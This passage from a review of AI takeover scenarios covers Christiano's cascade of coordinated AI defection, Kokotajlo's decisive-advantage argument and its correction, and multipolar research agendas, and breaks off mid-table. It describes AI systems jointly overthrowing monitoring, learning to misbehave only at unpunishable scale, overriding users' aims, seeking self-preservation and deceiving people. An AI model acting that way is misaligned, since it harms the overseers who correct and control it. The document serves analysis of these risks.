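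### Why many systems would turn at once

Unlike Bostrom's single AI, many AI systems might stop one another from taking over. In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to prevent one and police each other. He noted that all the world's leaders could launch coups on the same day, and the world might not recover, but that this does not make it likely. Wei Dai answered that military commanders had done something similar in China's warlord era, without especially strong coordination. He thought that today's leaders mostly don't because they have nothing to gain, but that AI systems might gain a great deal if they expected humans to take influence back from them or saw a chance to seize human property in the confusion.

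Ngo replied that it depends on how large the systems are. If each has about as much power as a company, it would be difficult for enough of them to coordinate against the rest. If each has as much as a country, it would be fairly easy. When he reread the post the following year, he found its description of the cascade too vague to show which shocks would be irrecoverable or how well the systems would have to cooperate, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario. (Christiano published a more concrete story in 2021.)

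Christiano gave a fuller answer to the question of coordination in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He described a world in which AI systems write most code, run factories and investment firms, and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people are too slow and understand too little. If one system misbehaves, the others stop it, so each system has good reason to stay loyal as long as it expects the others to do the same. But if it expects them to join a takeover, joining becomes the better choice. Christiano compared this to a revolt or a coup, which can also remain unthinkable for years and then succeed in days.

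A shock such as a war can lead loyal systems to revolt. War makes it harder for humans to notice and correct problems, and each system that breaks away makes a takeover look more likely to succeed. The outcome can depend on very small differences. Suppose there are a hundred systems, and a shock makes the first break away on its own. The second breaks away once it has seen one other do so, the third once it has seen two, and so on, until all hundred have broken away. If the second system instead waits until it has seen two others, only the first breaks away. Testing all hundred systems in advance would show almost no difference between the two cases, which is one reason to believe Christiano's claim that the danger would be hard to estimate.

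It also answers much of Ngo's objection, because the systems need neither a secret agreement nor shared goals. They do need to have the same flaw at the same time, which Christiano thought could happen if developers produce all the most advanced systems by similar methods. Following Drexler's advice to use AI systems that differ from one another would therefore make a takeover harder. Christiano described his conclusions as plausible at the level of tens of percent, and expected researchers to find fairly clear experimental evidence beforehand if the danger was real. But he warned against training small failures away. A system that gets a bad score for crashing its server might learn not to misbehave, or it might learn to misbehave only on a scale too large for anyone to punish.

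Christiano was more explicit about the combined strength of AI systems in the 2021 interview. When Filan asked how misaligned AI could be so much worse than a bad employee, Christiano said the comparison was not far off, except that there would be ten bad employees for every human. With 10 billion humans and 100 billion human-level AI systems, people would have "made some collective system much more powerful than humans". They could not easily stop delegating to it, because no other workers would be nearly as efficient, and in time the system would be able to prevent them from stopping. He expected AI systems to run most of the militaries that matter, unless people were very careful. Even so, by default he expected a gradual drift in which humans do not put up much of a fight, with violence mainly if humans resisted.

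In the talk, he said that even his optimistic scenarios include a time when all the AI systems together could overthrow humanity. Those scenarios turn out well because people do not reach that point until they have good reason to trust the systems. In February 2023 he thought humanity would probably survive if every deep-learning system then in existence revolted at once.

### What the story leaves out

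Dai did not think a single story, however broad, could cover most of the danger. He listed five other scenarios under the post:

- AI-powered propaganda drives everyone effectively insane.
- Groups of humans colonise the universe with the help of their AI systems, and each builds its own utopia, some of which are terrible.
- AI-run companies merge, because AI systems do not have the coordination problems that humans have. Some countries let one AI control their whole economy in order to compete, and it eventually gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity and turns on it.
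- AI systems fix their values early, partly to make merging easier, and so preserve a bad version of human values.
- The familiar takeover happens after all, because a great deal of unused computing power is available when someone finds the last missing piece.

Christiano sorted the list by whether solving intent alignment would address each item. He regarded the merging companies and the familiar takeover as factors that make his own scenario worse without changing its outline. He thought the other three were separate problems, which people would face even if every AI system tried to do what its users wanted. He had described a world close to business as usual so that readers could separate their doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about things that would increase it, such as war or a fast takeoff.

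Dai was not satisfied with this sorting. He thought the economies of scale that let AI-run companies merge had little to do with intent alignment, and propaganda that drives people mad looked to him like an extreme case of getting what people measure. He also worried that readers would remember one vivid story and forget the rest.

Dai's scenario of merging companies matters most for Bostrom's premise. Like Christiano's, it begins with many AI systems and a gradual transition, but it ends with one AI that can defeat everybody. If Dai is right about how easily AI systems could merge, a world of many systems might be only a stage on the way to a single dominant one. Christiano does not rule this out in his reply, and treats it as one of many ways the details could differ.

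### Hanson's objection from economics

Robin Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky that economic history gives little support to a sudden takeover. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) argued that Christiano's fears also did not fit the large body of economic research on principals and agents. A principal hires an agent to act for them, and the agent usually knows things that the principal does not. A plumber who needs two hours can charge for three if the customer cannot judge the work, and economists call this extra gain an agency rent. Hanson argued that principals' losses to such rents normally grow in proportion to what agents do for them, so when agents do twice as much, principals lose about twice as much and still come out ahead.

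Hanson read Christiano as claiming that losses would grow so much faster than benefits that more capable AI would leave people catastrophically worse off. He knew of nothing in the research to support this. Many things make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, unreliable information about results, and easy coordination between agents, but economists had not found that intelligence is one of them. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers, where it is far from obvious that the boy does worse by picking cleverer ones. He granted that AI might be a special case, but thought that those who say so should argue for it.

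Carlier and Davidson put the objection to Christiano, who replied that his scenario does not require unusually high rents. In his scenario, humans used to be "the sole superpower", and AI systems become a competitor that grows rich on ordinary rents. He compared this to China's rise, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. Suppose humans start with all the wealth, worth 100, and later own 300 while AI systems control 700. Every human may be richer, and no single decision to delegate to AI may have been a bad deal, but humanity's share has fallen from 100% to 30%. If the AI systems then use their wealth in a fight over the future, humans may lose everything.

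On this account, the catastrophe comes after the work is done, when the agents use what they have earned. Carlier and Davidson compared this to an employee who buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer. Economists who study agency rents do not count the murder as an agency rent. Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing research provides little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. They added that Hanson's reading had been reasonable, since Christiano wrote of measures no longer tracking what they were meant to measure and of people getting richer only "for a while".

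The reply brings Christiano very close to a worry that Hanson had mentioned and set aside. Hanson had written that AI systems that must be paid might save their income until they collectively controlled most capital, but he called this a well-known concern and not Christiano's. The main remaining difference is how the systems get rich. Christiano thinks their owners would otherwise keep the income, so the systems have to gain it through agency rents. The size of those rents still matters, and Hanson's research could help to estimate it. AI systems may earn very little if they compete hard for work, which they might do because anyone can copy a system cheaply.

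The king example is less reassuring than Hanson intended. Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal, consulted several specialists, and found only two papers. Economists have usually studied the opposite case. In his reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong noted that most models also assume that courts can enforce contracts, which very powerful agents might prevent. Carlier and Davidson thought this less important because AI systems might enforce the contracts themselves, and because people would stop using AI if they could not rely on it. The second reason is unconvincing, since in both parts of Christiano's story people keep trusting their systems until it is too late.

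Researchers have continued to find economists' principal-agent theory useful for studying AI. A reader's comment on Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment in which S. Phelps and R. Ranson gave a simple online shopping task to agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that both overrode the aims of the person they were acting for. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to teams in which one AI system hands out tasks to others. It cites recent evidence that agents based on language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and are willing to deceive humans or other agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses economics and the law of agency to analyse systems that now carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. This work supports Hanson's view that the theory applies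 to AI, and Christiano's view that the interests of AI systems can diverge from those of their users. Neither the experiment nor the evidence of deception establishes how large the losses will become.

### Who holds the advantage in each part

In Part I, a great number of AI systems working for companies, police forces and governments gain an advantage over humanity, including their owners. None of the systems has to be stronger than the others. This happens because humans delegate to whatever gets the best measurable results, and anyone who refuses falls behind. Humans can reverse the process as long as they can tell a good result from one that only looks good, but they may not notice when they lose that ability. Christiano later made this ending depend more on the mechanism of Part II. In a clarification that a reader quoted under the post, he called misaligned power-seeking the main way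 the problems of Part I become permanent.

In Part II, influence-seeking systems, again probably many of them, hold the advantage over humanity. Before the shock, none can beat both the humans and the other AI systems, which keeps them obedient. They gain their position by being selected in training and doing useful work for years, and they gain the advantage when enough of them stop obeying at once. After that, humans cannot recover. They could have recovered earlier by reducing their dependence on AI, but this would have been very expensive, and they probably would not have had a large enough warning to persuade them to do it.

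*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the estimates Christiano made in 2023. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, an 11% chance that a takeover kills most humans, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He therefore attributed slightly more than half of that last risk to something other than a takeover.

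## Kokotajlo on a single winner after a slow takeoff, 2019 to 2020

Christiano forecast a slow takeoff, and his stories of failure involve many AI systems, none strong enough to defeat all the rest. By 2019 some people were treating the two as one idea. They reasoned that if AI improves gradually, several projects will always be close behind the leader, so no single project or AI system will ever be able to take over the world. Daniel Kokotajlo had heard this argument several times, often from people who cited Christiano in support.

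The argument depends on gradual progress also being widely shared. But progress can be steady and still happen mostly inside one organisation, for instance if a government hires the best researchers and publishes nothing. It can also be sudden and shared, for instance if somebody posts a powerful new training method online and twenty laboratories adopt it within a week. The speed of a takeoff therefore does not determine how far apart the competitors will be. Nor is it obvious that a competitor close behind the leader is safe. A six-month gap is small between two car makers, but it may be very large in an economy that changes as much in six months as it once did in decades.

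### What a short lead is worth

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster." Even then, he argued, there is at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chooses to. Sotala had already described how a small edge in one dangerous skill could give a decisive advantage without a fast takeoff, whereas Kokotajlo's version relies on a general lead in technology.

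Kokotajlo worried less about human conquerors than about a misaligned AI inside the leading project, which might use the project's advantage to take over. A project with an aligned AI might hold back from taking over and, for example, help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

Kokotajlo drew his evidence from military history. He imagined rating countries by their ability to win wars, as Elo ratings do for chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He felt fairly confident that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least that chance of beating the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and the only danger to a modern fighter plane facing 30-year-old designs would be running out of ammunition. No country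 ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but he thought one that did could have taken over the world.

If technology advances ten times faster, progress that used to take 30 years takes three. If it advances a hundred times faster, the same progress takes 0.3 years, or less than four months. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years should be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

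One reader challenged Kokotajlo's military examples, including his suggestion that the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the world of 1910. The reader argued that German tanks would have run out of fuel, because Germany began the war without enough reserves and the industry of 1910 could not have supplied more. The reader also pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had a technological lead of about 30 years and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have captured the industry of western Europe in time, but admitted he might be wrong. The objections don't refute his general claim, but they suggest that advanced weapons are worth much less without an economy that can supply them. An AI project with brilliant designs but no factories might have the same problem.

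Another reader pointed out that the figure of 30 years comes from great powers, which already make up a sizeable part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and it would have to double nearly 17 times to match the whole. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide. By his rough, unchecked estimate, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income, and three years later he ruled it. This reply shifts the argument, because Cortés gained control of what was already in Mexico rather than outgrowing it.

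### Secrets, leaks and spies

People had told Kokotajlo that a project could get so far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project can publish a discovery or keep it secret, and everybody can use what the others publish. Suppose there are 1,000 public discoveries, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of ten rivals has 80. The rivals may have 800 secret discoveries between them, but they don't share them, so each can use only 1,080 discoveries while the leader can use 1,100. The leader is ahead of each rival even though it has made far fewer secret discoveries than all of them combined. If having more discoveries helps a project make new ones, the leader's margin will grow.

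Secrets can escape through leaks, spies, or products that competitors take apart and copy. Kokotajlo expected leaking and spying to become only a little faster, even if research became ten or a hundred times faster, because the people involved would still be humans working in companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He also saw no reason for investors to suddenly become impatient. DeepMind had lost money for years, and its parent company kept funding it. Britain had failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project.

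In the scenario he found plausible, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the acceleration. Governments or investors give them enormous sums, and the companies keep reading public research but publish none of their own. The leader starts a year ahead. Leaks, spying and sales cut this lead to six months, but by then, he wrote, six months equals 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. That requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, more than the 10 to 100 times he had assumed at the start. Under his original assumption, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches his threshold of 30 years.

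### The price of not trading

Christiano objected in the comments that a project that keeps its inventions to itself also loses most of the benefit of other people's inventions. Companies constantly pay to use each other's private technology, with money they earn by selling their own. A project that refuses to sell can soon afford less computing power than competitors that sell. Christiano thought this would matter a lot, because he expected AI progress to depend mostly on computing power, energy, data and other software, and much less on a few brilliant people talking to each other.

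Fast growth makes the problem worse. If total spending on AI doubles every year, a project with a fixed annual budget that starts at 8% of the total will fall to 1% after three years. An investor who can fund the leading project this year may soon be outspent by companies that sell their products and reinvest the profits. Kokotajlo came to accept much of this argument.

Wei Dai suggested that a company could get around this by selling the use of an AI system without revealing how it works, much as Google sells access to the results of its search algorithms. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole booming economy and spend the revenue on a secret project, whose funding would then grow as fast as everyone else's. He also thought a coalition formed to stop the leader would have trouble keeping its own secrets, since it would include far more people.

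Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a small project could do the same. If computing power decides the race, a project with more of it than everyone else combined must already account for a large share of the world's spending, and he wrote that such a project would be a coalition of states.

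### The mistake in the argument

A few months after the post appeared, Kokotajlo found a mistake in it that he thought none of the commenters had noticed. He had treated a lead measured in ideas as if it were a lead measured in time.

Suppose that each project normally gains access to 10 new ideas a year, and the leader knows 30 ideas that its nearest rival does not, which puts it three years ahead. Now progress speeds up tenfold, and each project gains 100 ideas a year. The rival can cover those 30 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas, and it would have to find the other 270 itself, since anything outsiders publish reaches the rival too.

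The same thing happens to a lead stated in years. If progress speeds up tenfold, a one-year lead is worth ten years of progress at the old speed, but only if it is still a one-year lead after the acceleration. If copying and leaks also speed up tenfold, the rival catches up in a tenth of a year, and the lead is worth one year of progress at the old speed, the same as before the acceleration.

In his review of the post, Kokotajlo compared the projects to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates with its own engine, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind, representing public research, provides nine-tenths of the push for both cars, the distance grows only slightly, and the second car soon needs much less than three seconds to cover it. He supposed that a leading project might discover 10% of its ideas itself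 and take the other 90% from outside. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

The chance of a single winner therefore depends more on how much of the progress comes from inside the leading project than on how fast AI improves. If the project's own secret work produces nearly all of the acceleration, a lead of the same number of months can become a much larger advantage. If most of the acceleration comes from research that everyone can use, a single winner becomes less likely. The people Kokotajlo had argued against were right about this second case, but it depends on who does the research, which a slow takeoff does not determine.

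### What survived the correction

Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong and recommended leaving the post out of a collection of LessWrong's best writing from 2019. Another reviewer disagreed, because the title claims only that a soft takeoff *can* lead to a decisive strategic advantage, which was still possible despite the mistake. Kokotajlo accepted this but thought the main argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, since there was "a strong automatic force" against a single winner whenever progress is widely distributed. The reviewer preferred to say that Kokotajlo had found out how a takeover after a slow takeoff would differ from one after a fast takeoff.

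Both were right about different claims. A single winner is still possible after a slow takeoff, but the estimate of at least 30% lost much of its support because it depended on the leader having a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years.

He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if it lasted, and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the world's strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. That share is much larger than the one in his wind example.

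One reader argued that spying might still speed up less than research, which would make secrets easier to accumulate than in earlier accelerations. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure it would outweigh the shrinking lead. Another reader asked why he did not measure the advantage directly in ideas. He conceded that his model was "a bit janky" and that this might be a better way.

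He also had a different idea of how a company might win. He thought it might use lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, all improved by AI, to gain control of the United States government rather than fight it. He usually imagined that AI systems the company had built or bought would already have taken it over. This route depends less on the company's size, because the company would take most of its eventual power from others.

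By the time of the review, Kokotajlo had shifted his attention from decisive advantages to the point of no return, which might come earlier. He now thought the most plausible disaster was a version of Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like* in which the rebelling AI systems form a coalition.

### A country that outgrows the others

The dispute over leaks returned in 2025. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage simply through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

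*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* sets the pace. Take *k* = 0.05 and two countries that begin with outputs of 2 and 1. After nine years, the larger produces 20 and the smaller about 1.8. A lead of two to one has become eleven to one, although neither economy jumped at any point.

The equation leaves out trade and copying. Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so Davidson argues that a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the other three quarters if they formed a bloc, and would need more than half. He considers copying the more serious obstacle. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, and the announcement made similar systems much easier for others to build. *Decisive Economic Advantage* discusses the related case of DeepSeek-R1,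 a Chinese model that in January 2025 appeared to match the best American models despite US export controls, but adds that similar models need not lead to similar economic results.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo answered that people would still take apart and copy new products at human speed, however quickly the leader invented them. He also expected fewer leaks, because AI systems would know the important secrets and the leader could keep them from leaking more easily than an industry full of people. Davidson asked why copying should speed up less than inventing if both sides use AI. Kokotajlo agreed that it would speed up almost as much if their AI systems were equally good, but he had in mind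 a leader whose systems were months ahead. He said that at a hundred times normal speed, a six-month lead would be equivalent to 50 years at normal speed.

This version largely avoids his earlier mistake, because the leader's own AI systems now produce most of its progress. It is also a narrower claim, since it requires one country to be well ahead during an extremely fast period of AI research, and others neither to attack it nor to blockade it effectively. Davidson came to think the United States could plausibly outgrow the world this way, but he considered it less certain and more complicated than Kokotajlo did.

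### The polarity problem

A lead is useful only if its holder can strike before the others are able to defend themselves. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out causal models to work out when one superintelligence will eliminate its competitors and when several will survive. In the simplest model, the leader's AI takes off first and a rival's follows after a lag *L*. Both takeoffs take the same time, *T*. The leader then needs a further time *A* to prepare an attack, and the rival needs *D* to prepare a defence. The attack comes at *T* + *A* and the defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*, so there is a single winner if

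*A* < *L* + *D*.

*T* cancels from both sides, so a ten-year takeoff and a ten-day takeoff give the same result in this model if the lag is the same.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes three, and the rival is 15 days behind. The rival's defence is ready after 18 days, before the attack, so the rival survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat these times as uncertain. With standard deviations of three days for the attack and the lag, and one day for the defence, they get a probability of about 0.3% for a single winner. If the lag grows by 15 days, to 30, the same calculation gives about 75%.

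The cancellation supports Kokotajlo's view that a slow takeoff does not rule out a single winner. But the model takes the lag as given, while his correction was about how the lag changes. A longer takeoff gives a rival more time to learn from public research, which could shorten *L* before either side is ready to fight. The model also assumes that an attack is either certain to succeed or certain to fail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if relative strength affects the odds, the course of the takeoff may matter after all.

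In their later models, the AI systems can weigh the odds before attacking, as in Sotala's chapter, so a leader may hold back if it is unsure that it is the leader. More rivals also make a single winner less likely, since the attacker has to defeat all of them. If the attacker had an independent 80% chance of defeating each of ten rivals, it would have about an 11% chance of defeating them all.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humanity would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner gives humanity a 10% chance, while a large population would include some aligned systems that could defend human interests. One reader doubted this calculation because every developer is likely to face the same difficulties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that humans could die in a long war between AI systems, even if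 some systems were on humanity's side.

They do not apply the model to a conflict between AI and humanity. Humans have no takeoff and therefore no lag, and disempowering them would probably look more like a conventional war than the cyberattacks the model is based on.

### An advantage over rivals without a jump

In Kokotajlo's argument, one project, one country, or an AI that has gained control of either holds an advantage over its rivals. AI gains an advantage over humanity only if the project loses control of its system. The holder gets ahead by starting early, producing much of the progress itself and keeping it secret. This doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, but a large share of the research has to be in one place.

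Others can reverse the process by refusing to trade with the leader, copying its technology or having a government take over the project, as long as the leader still depends on outside chips, materials or money. They lose these options as the leader becomes self-sufficient.

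## Research agendas for a world of many AI systems, 2018 to 2020

In Kokotajlo's corrected argument, a leader's prospects depend on what its rivals publish, copy and sell, so studying the leader's AI alone is not enough to assess them. Drexler's and Christiano's accounts similarly require looking beyond a single AI, because competition determines how much people delegate. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers set out agendas for studying such questions in five publications, drawing on political science, economics and game theory as well as computer science.

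### Four sources of catastrophe

The political scientist Allan Dafoe worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, as did Bostrom and Drexler. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) separated the technical question of how to build safe AI from the question of which institutions will build and use it. He asked readers to imagine a leading laboratory that concludes a big push of six to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. He wanted researchers to work out in advance what they would advise the laboratory and the governments around it to do.

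He named four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow.
- AI could lead great powers into war, for instance by rewarding whoever strikes first or by speeding up a crisis beyond human control.
- Developers could build broadly superhuman systems that do not share human values.
- Competition could erode values, as each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it cares about and what keeps it in the race.

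Only the third is Bostrom's danger. The other three could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

The erosion of values is the least familiar of the four risks. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One puts everything into growth and grows by 6% a year, while the other protects leisure and privacy and grows by 4%. After 50 years the first economy is about two and a half times as large as the second. If AI raises the growth rates to 60% and 40%, the same gap opens in seven years. The second country can keep its values and lose influence, or give them up. Competition does not always have this effect; car makers, for example, compete on safety when buyers will pay for it. The problem arises when the harm falls on other people, and Dafoe described all four risks as externalities of this kind.

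He treated both Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage and the speed of AI progress as open questions. He called a decisive strategic advantage an extreme form of power advantage, which may be more likely if new technology favours attackers or whoever moves first. Technology that favours defenders would make a multipolar world more stable.

One of Dafoe's concrete research problems is whether a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. A laboratory with a two-week lead cannot spend a year on safety tests and still finish first, as one with a two-year lead could. Dafoe found the proposition plausible but asked how robust it is, and cited a model by Johannes Hörner in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. He thought that if close races are more dangerous, it would arguably be better for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. That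 would also make it easier for one of them to gain an advantage over all its rivals. He left open whether safety would come from cooperation in a multipolar world or would require concentrated power.

### Harm without misuse or malfunction

Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called part of this problem structural risk in a short article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. People usually divide the dangers of a technology into misuse, where somebody does harm with it on purpose, and accidents, where it fails. Structural risk is a third category, in which technology makes harm more likely by changing the situation people are in. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of the railways before the First World War. The trains worked properly, but the rapid mobilisation they allowed made European leaders fear being the last to mobilise.

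An AI example is software that finds nuclear submarines by combining data from many sensors. Even if the software works perfectly and the country that owns it never plans an attack, a rival that relies on hidden submarines can no longer be sure it could retaliate, so it may disperse its weapons or prepare to fire them sooner. Each step is defensive, but together they make war more likely. The research problem is to work out which uses of AI would change the balance between attack and defence in this way, and whether governments could tell a defensive use from an offensive one.

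Structures also affect the other two kinds of risk, since a company under heavy competitive pressure has less time to prevent accidents. This makes the term useful for asking why a mistake happened, but it also makes it very broad, because almost any disaster has some cause in the surrounding situation. Andrew Critch later complained, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid little attention to the feedback that keeps such processes going. (A robust agent-agnostic process is his term for a collective process that continues whichever agents carry out its steps.)

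### How faithful AI systems can cause a disaster

Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examines what happens when powerful AI systems bargain with one another. Clifton worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which focuses on futures with enormous amounts of suffering. The danger the agenda describes is that AI systems will fail to cooperate when the stakes are very high, and carry out threats or fight wars that leave every side worse off.

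A main concept is credibility. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and an AI system may be much better than a human government at binding itself to a course of action, for instance by showing that its code leaves it no choice. This ability can help the two sides reach agreements, because they can make credible promises, but it can also do harm if both bind themselves to incompatible demands.

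Suppose two countries let AI systems negotiate over a disputed sea lane. Each system can yield, which means accepting a compromise, or commit itself irrevocably to its full demand. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B yields | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A commits** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

If both yield, they share the lane. But if A expects B to yield, A does better by committing, which gets it 3 instead of 2. If A expects B to commit, A does better by yielding, which gets it 1 instead of −10. The two stable outcomes are therefore those in which one side commits and the other yields, and each side prefers the one in which it commits.

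If the systems have no way to agree on who should yield, there is also an equilibrium in which both act at random. Let *p* be the probability that B commits. A's expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*) + *p* = 2 − *p* if it yields, and 3(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 3 − 13*p* if it commits. These are equal when *p* = 1/12. The same calculation applies to B, so each system commits with probability 1/12 and neither can gain by changing its behaviour.

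Both systems commit in 1/12 × 1/12, or 1/144, of encounters, so the chance of at least one disaster in 100 encounters is 1 − (143/144)¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. This is true even though both systems are completely faithful to their owners and make no mistakes in their calculations. Each country's average payoff is about 1.92, close to the 2 it would get from permanent compromise, so an ordinary performance review would find little wrong before the first disaster.

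The outcome also depends heavily on institutions and on the payoffs. If both systems trusted the same coin toss to decide who commits, each would receive 2 on average and the disaster would never happen. If a collision gave each side −100 instead of −10, the probability of committing would fall to 1/102, and the chance of a disaster in 100 encounters would be only about 1%. This gives some reason to expect rational systems to be more careful when more is at stake, but only if each knows how bad the collision would be for the other and correctly judges the other's resolve.

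One of Clifton's research problems is whether developers can use surrogate goals to make threats less harmful. A developer would give an AI system an extra, harmless aim, such as preventing the destruction of a worthless object, and make the system care about it as much as about its owner's real interests. An extortionist could then threaten the object instead, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. It is unclear whether the system would keep this aim as it became more capable, or whether its opponents would believe it had the aim.

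### Prepotent AI

Clifton's agenda is about conflict among AI systems. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked more broadly how AI could lead to human extinction and which existing lines of research might help prevent it. Critch was at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger at the University of Montreal. They examined 29 research directions and considered how each could do harm.

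"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020) avoids the word "superintelligence" because an AI system could threaten humanity without being better than humans at nearly everything. It instead defines "prepotent" AI as AI whose deployment would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has transformed the Earth so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The transformation must also be one that no group of humans could stop or reverse, even if everyone suddenly agreed that it should end. Changing only its form doesn't count as stopping it.

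Critch and Krueger described three abilities that might each be enough. A system could do research and engineering better than all the world's experts together. It could copy itself and use up resources too fast for people to intervene, as a virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent than the animal. Or it could manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources.

Neither condition mentions rivals, so a prepotent system, unlike one with a decisive strategic advantage, may have many equals. It may also be a group of systems, because Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, whether the units cooperate or compete. The definition therefore covers the peaceful and permanent loss of control that fitted neither of Sotala's two levels of advantage. If automated companies run the economy and humans can no longer stop them, the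 companies are collectively prepotent, even if nobody has died and no company could defeat the rest.

The definition distinguishes losing control from dying out. Once prepotent AI is deployed, humans can't stop the change it brings, but they may still be able to steer it. Critch and Krueger call prepotent AI misaligned only if it makes human survival impossible. They expect this by default, because people need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would remove one of these conditions if they went on long enough.

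The human fragility argument is most convincing for a system that nobody has tried to make safe. Developers don't pick their systems at random from all possible ones. Critch and Krueger accept that careful, coordinated work would lower the risk, but they say nobody has a theory rigorous enough to tell by how much.

The test of unanimous agreement is very strict. Suppose people could still shut down the automated companies, but only if every major government did so in the same month. The companies would not be prepotent, because people could stop them by acting together, yet the shutdown might never happen. Critch and Krueger recognise that humanity could go extinct even if it could have saved itself at every step, but they set this case aside. This omission is awkward in an agenda that takes failures of coordination so seriously, because the point of no return may come well before anything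 meets the definition.

### One or many humans, one or many AI systems

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI as delegation, and sort cases by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems. An institution counts as one stakeholder if its members are united enough. Farming along a river can illustrate all four types:

| Humans / AI systems | Example |
|---|---|
| Single/single | A farmer lets one AI system run the irrigation |
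| Single/multi | The farmer uses separate systems for water, machinery and sales |
| Multi/single | All the farmers share one system that divides up the river |
| Multi/multi | Each farmer has a system, and the systems compete for the same water |

In each case, people need to be able to understand what the AI will do, give it instructions, and regain control when the first two fail. A farmer with one system can study its plans, correct them and switch off the pumps. With several farmers and several systems, it is much less clear who may inspect a neighbour's system or switch it off. The systems might also drain the river together even if each one follows its owner's instructions perfectly.

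Most technical safety research had been about one human and one AI system, a natural place to start since getting a machine to do what even one person wants is difficult. But Critch and Krueger argue that a method that lets one person delegate safely to one system would soon lead to many people delegating to many systems. Outsiders would want a share in controlling a powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have good commercial reasons to sell copies, and other laboratories would try to build their own.

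This claim is about incentives, and secrecy or government control could delay the result, as Kokotajlo's quiet laboratories would. If the claim is right, a single project's lead is unlikely to last, and researchers who prepare only for the first system will be prepared for only a short period.

### How people might make the mistake

Critch and Krueger list five direct routes to the deployment of misaligned prepotent AI and four social conditions that make these routes more likely:

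| Level | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
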